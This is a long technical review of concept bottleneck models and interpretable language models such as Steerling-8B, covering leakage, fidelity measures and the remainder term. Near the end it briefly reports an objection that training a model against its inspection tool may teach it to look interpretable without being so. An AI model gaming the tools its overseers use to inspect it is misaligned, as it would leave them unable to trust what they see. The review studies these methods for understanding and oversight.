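Even a post-hoc bottleneck needs someone to choose the concepts. Label-free CBMs, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, use a language model for this. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a recent version that prompts the language model for concepts six times per class, then drops any that are longer than 30 characters or nearly synonymous with one already kept. On CIFAR-100, this left about 17 of 26 concepts per class.

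A label-free CBM gets its concept values from CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It trains its concept layer to reproduce CLIP's similarity between the image and each concept's name, then fits a sparse linear h. Nobody has to label any concepts, so the method works for almost any set of classes.

The drawback is that "black wings" now stands for a similarity score rather than for black wings. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* shows that CLIP, when used this way, is often wrong about whether a concept is present. Some of the generated concepts are not visible at all. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found "warm to the touch" on the list of concepts for skin lesions.

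Corrections can also lower accuracy. In Park's tests on CIFAR-10, a label-free CBM's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 corrections, while the latent class model's rose from 87.7% to 89.9% using the same image network. The label-free model has no natural way to take a yes-or-no answer, because its h was fitted to continuous scores. The "true" values in this test also came from CLIP, so the test shows how the models respond to new concept values, not to human knowledge.

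Detector-guided labels are meant to tie concepts more firmly to the image. VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), uses an object detector that can search a picture for anything described in words. If the detector finds a "red beak", the image gets that label, and the concept layer trains on these labels. However, the original version looked for each concept only in images of the classes it was assigned to. A concept marked present only for cardinals is almost the same as the label "cardinal", so it effectively passes the class to the output. De Santis and colleagues found that this version came close to an ordinary network's accuracy on birds with only one or two concepts per prediction. When they searched for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially.

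### Bottlenecks as surrogates

A bottleneck can also be a surrogate for an existing model, and then its fidelity needs measuring.

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains an encoder that compresses an image into a few concept values and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. For each model being explained, a mask selects the relevant concepts, and a decision tree with gradual splits uses them to predict the model's output. One term in the training loss penalises disagreement between the tree's prediction and that output. People name the concepts afterwards by watching how the rebuilt image changes as one value varies.

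Pan and colleagues also use the decoder to train the surrogate. They choose concept values, decode them into new images, run the target on these and train the surrogate on the results. This is TREPAN's idea of querying the network for more labels, applied to images. They tested the method on images of three handwritten digits, each 0, 1 or 5.

| What the target predicts | Concepts used | Score without generated images | Score with generated images |
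|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even | 1 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Whether the last two digits match | 2 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

Pan and colleagues present these scores as evidence of fidelity but label them "accuracy", so it is unclear whether they compared the surrogate with the target or with the true digits. The result for the sum is weak because the tree can't just add the digits, as a person who knew them would. As the concept for the third digit rises, the digit goes from 0 to 5 to 1, so the tree has to split three such scales into intervals and list the combinations.

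A method from MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, reported in 2026, converts a trained image classifier into a CBM using concepts that the classifier has already learned. De Santis and colleagues call it M-CBM. It has four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the classifier's activations from a few active units at a time, splits those activations into candidate concepts.
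2. The language model GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a unit and ten that do not, and names the difference.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. A new concept layer trains on these marks, and a sparse linear h trains on the true classes.

Steps 3 and 4 are included because a name is only a guess about what a unit responds to, and training a new layer on the named concept makes the name more likely to be right. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts in the ImageNet version. ImageNet is a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

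To compare methods fairly, De Santis and colleagues limit how many concepts a prediction uses. They multiply each concept's logit by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach at least 95% of the total. If the contributions are 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4, the count is four. The table shows accuracy when the average count is five. The detector-guided models in the table are the ones that search for every concept in every image, which would have taken about 300 days of processor time on ImageNet.

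| Data | Original network | Label-free | Detector-guided | M-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 61.4% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | – | 72.2% |

M-CBM is clearly the best of the bottlenecks, but it still trails the original network by 3 to 7 points. In MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis acknowledges that opaque models still do better. In the paper, five concepts per prediction is an average rather than the limit the article describes, and smaller contributions can still affect the output.

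Short explanations can make a model's errors easier to find and correct. In one of the paper's examples, the model labelled a skin lesion as a carcinoma because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis.

De Santis and colleagues ask whether such CBMs can serve as interpretable approximations of the original network, but one can't tell from their accuracy table. On ImageNet, the two models could give the same answer on anywhere from 48% to 96% of images and still have the reported accuracies.

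AnyBottle comes closer to selecting concepts for fidelity. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, also start with a sparse autoencoder's units, but keep only those that help to reproduce the outputs of an opaque "teacher". The teacher is usually a small neural network that classifies the same activations. Each round works as follows:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible with a linear combination of the concepts chosen so far. What remains is the residual R.
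2. Take the inputs with the largest residuals, and find the parts of them that matter to the teacher but not to the current bottleneck.
3. Among the concepts active in those parts, add the one with the highest score ‖cⱼ·R‖/‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists concept j's activations over the whole dataset.

In the running example, suppose the teacher outputs x₁·x₂ for inputs spread symmetrically around zero, and the candidate concepts are "x₁ is positive", "x₂ is positive" and "the signs agree". The product averages zero when x₁ is positive and also when x₂ is positive, so the first two concepts score zero. "The signs agree" scores high and is selected first. If the autoencoder had not found that concept, selection could stop with nothing chosen, although a linear h could not have used the two sign concepts anyway.

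After concept selection, Stammer and colleagues train the final linear predictor h on true classes, randomly dropping later concepts so that h can also predict from the first few. It can then stop using further concepts once its confidence is high enough. For one photograph of a gorilla, h passed 90% confidence with two concepts, while for a polar bear it took 14 to reach 95%.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 points less accurate than its teacher. With randomly chosen concepts, the bottleneck needed 231 and was 2.1 points less accurate. On a collection of news articles, 94 concepts were enough to come within 0.2 points of a teacher that scored about 90%. Skin lesions were harder, and the bottleneck needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy.

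These are again differences in accuracy, not rates of agreement. The distinction matters in a test on sentences from medical abstracts, where the teacher, a language model with no training for the task, was right only about 28% of the time and AnyBottle's bottleneck was right 44% of the time. With every class weighted equally, the two must therefore disagree on at least 16% of sentences. The final training on true classes made the bottleneck more accurate but less faithful to the teacher.

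The selection step has the opposite weakness. It favors concepts that match the teacher whether or not the teacher is right, so if the teacher identifies huskies by the absence of snow, AnyBottle will tend to choose snow as a concept. Stammer and colleagues accept this but argue that a person can check a few dozen named concepts for such shortcuts, though not several thousand.

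## Whether concepts carry only what their names say

A CBM explains its output through its concept values, so each value has to represent only the concept it is named after. The value for "black wings" might also contain extra information, such as a hint about the species, which is known as leakage. It might instead respond to something else entirely, such as the background. Neither fault necessarily lowers the model's accuracy, and leakage often raises it.

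### Leakage in the running example

In the running example, suppose all four combinations of signs are equally common. The concepts are again "x₁ is positive" and "x₂ is positive", and h is linear. If h receives the true values, 0 or 1, it can get at most 75% of cases right. Now suppose it receives these probabilities instead:

| Signs of x₁ and x₂ | ĉ₁ | ĉ₂ | ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
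| + and + | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Positive |
| + and − | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Not positive |
| − and − | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Positive |
| − and + | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Not positive |

Both concepts are predicted correctly in every row, since each probability is above 0.5 exactly when the concept is true. But the linear rule "ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ is above 0.75" also predicts every class correctly. The additional 25 points of accuracy come from differences between probabilities on the same side of 0.5, which should not matter. For example, 0.9 and 0.6 both indicate that x₁ is positive, but 0.9 occurs only in cases of the positive class and 0.6 only in the others.

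Correcting the concepts then makes the model less accurate. If a person replaces ĉ₁ with its true value in every case, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. If they replace both values, the sums become 2, 1, 0 and 1, and the rule is correct only for the first row.

### The first reports

Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in jointly trained CBMs in 2021, and Mahinpei and colleagues then found it in sequentially trained ones, according to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). Leakage is unsurprising in joint training, where errors in the final output also shape the concept values. In sequential training, the concept predictor g is fully trained before h, but its probabilities still contain traces of the input that h can learn to use. For example, a network that recognises the digit 4 may give a handwritten 9 a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than it gives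 a handwritten 2, because a 9 looks more like a 4.

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a model that decided from only two concepts whether a digit was odd or even. Their paper, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), concludes that the extra information can make the final predictor harder to interpret. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a prediction. They found that a concept predictor can be accurate even when it relies on features that don't belong to the concept, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

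In 2022, Havasi and colleagues linked leakage to concept sets that do not fully determine the outcome, and proposed passing only 0 or 1 to h. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega call this an ad hoc bottleneck. The restriction does work in the running example, where 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1 and accuracy returns to 75%.

### Measuring leakage

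Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept value holds about the outcome y:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y) ] / H(y) )

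Here cᵢ is the concept's true value and H is entropy. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted values hold about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)) )

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the running example gets 1 on both. The true sign of x₁ gives no information about the class, but each of the four values of ĉ₁ determines it. Similarly, the two signs are independent, but ĉ₁ determines ĉ₂.

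Parisini and colleagues tested the scores by comparing them with the damage done by corrections. They gave each model the true values of all its concepts, then subtracted its accuracy from that of an h trained on true values. In the running example, the difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Across eight datasets, the correlation of this difference with concepts-task leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and with interconcept leakage from 0.41 to 0.86. With an older measure, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Parisini and colleagues write that both new scores do better than the old one on every dataset, but in their figures this is true only of concepts-task leakage, while interconcept leakage does better on five of the eight.

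These correlations are high enough to help a developer choose between models, but too low to predict how a particular model will respond to corrections. On skin lesions, a correlation of 0.49 means concepts-task leakage accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The scores also cover concepts only one at a time or in pairs. If two concept values each carried an extra random-looking bit, and the class depended on whether the bits matched, both scores would be zero.

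Leakage can be completely invisible in ordinary accuracy scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on synthetic images of coloured shapes, changing only λ, the weight on concept errors during training. Both predicted the concepts and the outcome with an accuracy of 1.000. When given the true concept values, one lost no accuracy, while the other scored 67 points lower than an h trained on true values.

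Park uses two tests that don't require estimating mutual information. One retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images. The labels then contain no information about the image or its class, so the accuracy of a model that really predicts through them should fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The other checks whether accuracy drops when true concept values replace the model's predictions of them. Park's latent class model showed no sign of leakage, while a label-free CBM leaked strongly because its h gets class information from continuous similarity scores.

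### Causes of leakage

In the running example, the two signs fully determine the class, but a linear h can't compute it from them. Training can then reduce the error only by distorting the concept values. Parisini and colleagues found the same effect in three synthetic datasets. In seven of nine comparisons, leakage was higher when the outcome was a nonlinear function of the concepts than when it was a linear one. A developer who chooses a linear h for readability may therefore get concepts that are harder to interpret.

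Missing concepts have a similar effect. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses. When Parisini and colleagues removed many of the concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

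Leakage can occur even when the true concept values are enough to predict the outcome. In the simplest experiment, the outcome is positive if either of two concepts is true, so a linear h can compute it from their true values. With λ at 0.01, the predicted values for the first concept were still distributed more like the outcome than like the concept. Raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it, and when λ was above about 10, the models began to learn the outcome poorly.

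Concept embedding models leak by design, because h receives a whole vector for each concept. Parisini and colleagues point out that removing up to 90% of the concepts from the bird data leaves these models' accuracy essentially unchanged.

They also found a possible reason corrections work so well in some of these models. The random corrections used in training select whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the truth. The network can therefore reduce its error by storing better information about the outcome in the vector it predicts to be correct. A person who later corrects the concept selects that vector, along with the extra information in it. This effect appeared on the bird data and one synthetic dataset, but not on three others. A good response to corrections is therefore not evidence of low leakage in concept embedding models.

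### A missing constraint in training

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage follows from the way CBMs are defined. Training requires that the internal value zⱼ be sufficient to predict concept j, but doesn't require zⱼ to exclude other information. A zⱼ that encoded the entire image would meet the requirement, as long as the concept could be recovered from it.

Their proposed fix, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty on the distance between zⱼ and a fixed target, which for a yes-or-no concept is 3 if present and −3 if absent. In the running example, this would pull together the first-concept values for (+, +) and (+, −), and the accuracy of a linear h would fall back towards 75%. They consider this loss appropriate, since the lost accuracy did not come from the concepts.

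One test of whether concepts carry only what their names say used concept sets that deliberately left out relevant information. The task was to identify an object's shape in images from MPI3D and Shapes3D, two collections with controlled properties. The stochastic concept bottleneck model in the table places its bottleneck after the internal values, so h receives only concept predictions.

| Accuracy | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
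|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| CBM | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Stochastic CBM | 24.2% | 29.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% |
| Minimal CBM, strongest penalty | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, every model predicted the concepts perfectly. On MPI3D, the concepts alone support only about 24% accuracy, so roughly 76 points of the ordinary CBM's accuracy came from information other than the concepts.

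The results are weaker for photographs. Almudévar and colleagues also measured how much the internal values reduced uncertainty about relevant properties missing from the concepts. The strongest penalty cut this reduction from 28.1% to zero on MPI3D, but only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10. On the birds, where there was little to remove, it fell from 3.8% to 2.4%. The researchers acknowledge that removing all the extra information is still difficult for highly varied images.

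### Random directions in place of concepts

Post-hoc CBMs, which add a bottleneck to a network that is already trained, can be accurate even if their concepts are meaningless. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random directions and trained only h. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of directions and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random directions. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, a bird dataset and a synthetic dataset.

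A small example shows why. Suppose a bottleneck shows these two values, under whatever names the developer likes:

u = x₁ + 2x₂

v = 3x₁ − x₂

Then x₁ = (u + 2v)/7 and x₂ = (3u − v)/7, so h can recover both inputs and compute anything that depends on them.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that h can sometimes recover all of a network's activations from far fewer directions than there are activations. Suppose the activations vary in only m independent ways, so that a = Uz, where z has m entries. If the rows of P are K random directions, the bottleneck's values are PUz. When K is at least m, PU almost certainly has full rank, so h can solve for z and recover every activation. For example, a network with 512 activations that vary in only 20 independent ways would need just 20 random directions.

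Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. The exact result doesn't hold for a curved surface, but a related theorem implies that the number of directions needed grows mainly with the surface's dimension. A post-hoc CBM with several hundred concepts can therefore be accurate regardless of what its concepts are called.

### Concepts from the wrong images or labels

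To check the concepts themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic images of single objects with known shape, colour and texture. They tested each bottleneck with two versions of h, one trained on the bottleneck's outputs as usual and one that applied the correct rule for mapping concepts to the 36 classes.

| Source of the concepts | Concepts right | Accuracy with learned h | Accuracy with correct rule |
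|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures show up when h is learned. When the correct rule replaces the learned h, the accuracy of two of the bottlenecks falls to 21% or lower, while those based on CLIP and DINOv3 labels keep much of their accuracy.

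The object detector's concepts were right 85% of the time, yet its 4% result is barely better than guessing, because it often failed to find concepts that were present. Each image has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent. A bottleneck that nearly always predicts "absent" will therefore usually be right but useless for identifying the object.

The abstract patterns failed because of covariate shift, where the definition of a concept stays the same but the images look different. A direction that separates striped from plain patterns may not separate striped from plain objects. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this risk by training a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images. If its error rate is ε, the estimated divergence between the two sets is 2(1 − 2ε), and an upper bound on the concept error includes half of this divergence. When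 the classifier is always right, that half is 1, so the bound is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The divergence estimate is more useful for ranking sets of concept images. It needs no concept labels for the task, and in the synthetic tests its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9.

The main problem with machine-made labels is errors that follow a pattern. If a quarter of the labels for "striped" are wrong at random, striped images have the label 75% of the time and other images 25% of the time, so a classifier can still separate them. But if a labeller marks "boat" wherever it detects water, the classifier learns to recognise water. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for a standard family of models, imperfect labels do no harm if their errors are uncorrelated with the network's activations.

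They suggest using this correlation to rank labelling methods, but their own results show that it can mislead when used alone. It ranks the object detector first (0.142), then CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), the reverse of their order under the correct rule. Measuring the correlation also requires true concept labels for at least a sample.

Wrong concepts and leakage can occur separately. The bottleneck trained on images from the task predicted every concept correctly, but its learned h still used information beyond the concepts. The correct rule can't use leaked information, but it gives wrong answers when the concepts are wrong.

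### Completeness and the complexity of the test

Researchers also search existing networks for concepts that nobody has named in advance, and then need to know whether those concepts account for the network's output. A common measure is the completeness score from a 2020 paper by Yeh and others, *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. A small two-layer network learns to rebuild the target's activations from the concept values, and the rest of the target then makes predictions from the rebuilt activations. The score is

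completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With ten classes, chance accuracy is 10%. If the target model's accuracy is 90% and the accuracy using only the concepts is 82%, completeness is (82 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.9.

A high score is weak evidence for the same reason that a CBM's accuracy is. The rebuilding network may extract information from the concepts that no reader could. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that the surrogate in such a test stands for the mental work a reader has to do, so it should be as simple as possible and use everything in the explanation. Their surrogate, SURF, multiplies each concept value by the importance the explanation assigns to it and adds the results.

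Kumar and Ahuja compared the measures on explanations of known quality. A perfect explanation consisted of the weights of the target's own final layer, while a worthless one had random concepts and random importances. With the rebuilding network, which had about a million learned parameters, the worthless explanation scored 97.6% for accuracy and the perfect one only 9.0%. When they trained the network with a different loss, both explanations scored about 6%. SURF, which has no learned parameters, gave the perfect explanation 100%.

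In another test, with the correct concepts but random importances, SURF's accuracy was still 97.5%, but the correlation between its ranking of the classes and the target's was only 0.13. SURF's final scores therefore count errors on all classes. By these scores, several methods with visually convincing concepts were unfaithful.

SURF's sum suits explanations that give each concept a weight, but is too strict for some others. In the running example, a reader who knows both signs can always work out the class from a four-row table, while a weighted sum of the signs is right at most 75% of the time. The test should match how readers are told to use the explanation. SURF also applies only to the target's final layer, which is already linear.

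### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on concept embedding models, defends some kinds of leakage. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model without leakage cannot use anything important that the list omits, even if it is clearly visible in the image. Since users rarely accept a large loss of accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that practical models have to leak, and that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

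On this view, leakage is "benign" if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and is separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. In the running example, a model that has to predict the product itself from the two signs alone has an R² of only 0.56 for evenly spread inputs. If the model also has an unnamed value r = |x₁·x₂|, and outputs r when the signs agree and −r when they differ, its output is exact. If it gets the sign of x₁ wrong at (2, 3), it predicts −6, and correcting that concept changes the prediction to 6 without affecting r.

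The leak in the table at the start of this section is not benign. The signs already determine the class, so the leak supplies nothing the concepts lack, and a correction overwrites the values that contain the extra information. The remedy is a more flexible h.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss term that penalises wrong outputs when all concepts have their true values. The main test used only 22 of the 112 concepts in the bird data. The leaky model also had 500 unnamed activations.

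| | Leaky model | Independently trained CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species right | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| AUROC for concepts | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The leaky model also did better when it received corrections, and its h appeared to use the concepts in much the same way. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.45 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.01.

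This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to interfere with corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it sometimes does, and shows that several leaky designs hardly respond to corrections when concepts are missing. Adding the new loss term made them respond.

The evidence that leaky models remain interpretable is much weaker. The overlap does not show how much of a prediction comes from the named concepts, because five large weights can matter less than 500 small ones. The response to corrections doesn't show it either. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained an opaque network with the new loss term, overwriting 22 of its internal values with true concept values during training. The network had no bottleneck and no loss for predicting concepts, but it learned to respond to corrections too.

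Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This confuses the model's output with the true outcome. In the independent CBM, the 22 concept values leave out much of what distinguishes one species from another, but they determine which species the model names. A reader could reproduce its answer, right or wrong, from the values and weights. In the leaky model, 500 unnamed activations also affect the answer, so the concept values and their weights are not enough to reproduce it.

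The choice therefore depends on what the concepts are for. The leaky model is better for a birdwatcher who wants the right species and can correct a few concepts, but an auditor who needs to know what a decision was based on is better off with the independent one, because an unnamed activation in the leaky model could be responding to the background. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

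Barbiero and colleagues took a middle position in 2025. They accept that leaked information about the outcome can be useful if well controlled, but consider leakage between concepts always undesirable. Parisini and colleagues, who are stricter, advise developers to first train several versions of h, from linear to complex, on the true concept values. If none is accurate enough and no more concept labels are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model.

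Most published tests provide little evidence on this disagreement, because they use data in which the concepts are complete. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on CBMs and found that 72 used the bird data. The concept labels in that data describe species, so the full list identifies every species by construction. Espinosa Zarlenga had to delete 90 of the 112 concepts to make the list incomplete, which is the situation that the defence of leakage is about.

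## Language models built from or approximated by readable parts

The bottleneck models described so far choose one label from a fixed list. A language model writes text by choosing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of often more than 100,000 tokens. It gives each token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A short list of concepts could not cover everything that affects the choice of the next word in a recipe or the next line of a program.

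Developers have tried two ways around this problem. Some build a layer of concepts into the model and train the two together. Others take a finished model and replace some of its layers with readable parts, producing a surrogate that can generate text.

### Concept bottlenecks for text

The first text bottlenecks could only classify texts, and labeling their concepts was expensive. The Text Bottleneck Model, for example, fits a linear predictor to concept labels that GPT-4 writes for each text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) avoids GPT-4 labels by scoring each text's similarity to each concept's name, which makes the method practical for datasets of more than 500,000 texts. A layer of the language model learns to predict these scores, and a linear layer uses them to predict a class. The method resembles the label-free CBM for images and has the same weakness, because each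 concept's value is only a similarity score.

The same work covers text generation, where the concepts can be as broad as world news, sport, business and technology. Four topics can't determine the next word, so the model also has unnamed units, and both sets feed into the logits. A reader can see how much "sport" raised the logit of "goalkeeper", but not why the model wrote "goalkeeper" instead of "referee", because that choice depends mostly on the unnamed units. They play a role similar to the residual path in a post-hoc CBM.

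### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a much larger attempt at the same idea. Guide Labs, a start-up, released the 8-billion-parameter model in February 2026. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company called it the first model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues published a technical report in June, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), and an August version added results for a model tuned to follow instructions.

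Most language models write from left to right. Steerling-8B instead fills in hidden tokens within blocks of 64, in any order. For each token, its 32 layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers that an ordinary model would turn directly into logits. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts, whose names Guide Labs fixed before training. The second, û, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The third, ε, is defined as the remainder. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active for any one token.

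The step from hidden state to logits is linear, so the logit of a token y splits in the same way:

logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the list of weights for that token. Concept i, with activation kᵢ and vector Kᵢ, adds kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) to the token's logit. For example, if kᵢ is 0.5 and Kᵢ·W_y is 4, the concept adds 2. Raising kᵢ to 0.75, with everything else fixed, adds exactly 1 more.

This sum would be exact for any set of concepts. If someone replaced all the concept vectors with random ones, ε would change to compensate, the three parts would still add up to h, and the model would write the same text. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a decomposition can be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the model relies mostly on the remainder. Their training method therefore randomly drops part of the remainder, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't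 rely on it. Early in training, they also often replace the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones.

### The size of the remainder

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through the concepts by ignoring the signs of the three terms and dividing the sum of the first two by the sum of all three. The remainder's share was 14.9% after the main training run, 12.4% after a second run with more mathematics and code, and 10.7% after instruction tuning.

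These shares don't show how much the known concepts explain on their own, because the measure counts known and discovered concepts together. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets the discovered concepts afterwards by looking at which words each one makes more likely.

A small remainder can also decide which word the model writes. Here is an invented example with two candidates:

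| Token | Known concepts | Discovered concepts | Remainder | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "risk" | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| "reward" | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

The concepts account for 90% of the logit for "risk", but without the remainder the model would prefer "reward".

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, removing the remainder entirely from a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, lowered its accuracy from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder.

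Even the part of a prediction that passes through concepts can be hard to summarise, because a short list of concepts may cover very little of the prediction. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The top concepts for a passage of the answer have sensible names but low values, with "Risk and Danger" at 0.017 and "Investing and Capital Markets" at 0.011. If these figures are shares of the output, the five concepts listed add up to about 5%. If they are logits, they barely affect any word's probability.

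### Benchmark scores and compute

Guide Labs produced all the Steerling-8B results in the table below and took most of the other models' scores from published reports. The scores come from seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics for the base models, and six for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Base model, average | Tuned model, average |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
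| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as within about 10% of these models on average. That is roughly right for the base model, which is 11% below the others' mean of 57.8, but after tuning the gap is 26%. All the comparison models were released between 2023 and early 2025, so Steerling-8B is far behind current models.

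The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so neither gap measures how much the concepts reduce performance. Training Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and the main run lasted around three weeks on 320 graphics processors.

A better test is to train the same kind of model with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues did this at several sizes and found that, as compute increased, prediction error fell at least as fast with the layer as without it. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* accordingly calls interpretability a "fixed tax". This result is encouraging, but Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest models in the comparison. The concept layer also took up most of the parameters in the smallest models that had one, which put them at a disadvantage and exaggerates how quickly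 models with concepts improve with scale.

The trend in the same small models implied that the remainder's share would be 8.1% for Steerling-8B, but the actual figure before instruction tuning was 12.4%. Concepts carried more of the output as models grew, but less than the trend predicted.

### Whether the labels are true of the computation

Guide Labs got its concept names by having a language model tag 44 million passages and grouping the tags into concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion training passages with these concepts. To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people lists of words typical of the passages with a given label and asked them to rate how well different names fitted, from 1 to 5. The automatic names scored 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names other people had written and 2.08 to 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. The test covered only 34 concepts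 and gives no evidence about what Steerling-8B computes, but it is good evidence that the names describe the labelled text.

An online forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training rewards the model for matching its concept activations to labels, so the model might look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce the results the tool checks for without becoming any easier to understand.

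Guide Labs does not seem to have replied to the post, but the technical report addresses part of it. The concepts do have a causal effect, because their contributions are terms in the logit. Madsen and colleagues also accept that the concepts can leak. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also encodes gender, so the label is incomplete even though the arithmetic is correct. They promise a guarantee only for particular attribution questions, not an account of the whole model.

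A more serious version of the objection remains, because the 32 layers below the concepts are as opaque as those in any language model. These layers could select the word "diversify" for reasons nobody can read, and then activate "Investing" because that concept goes with the word. The explanation would be correct that the concept raises the logit of "diversify", but the reason for selecting the word would still be hidden in the layers below.

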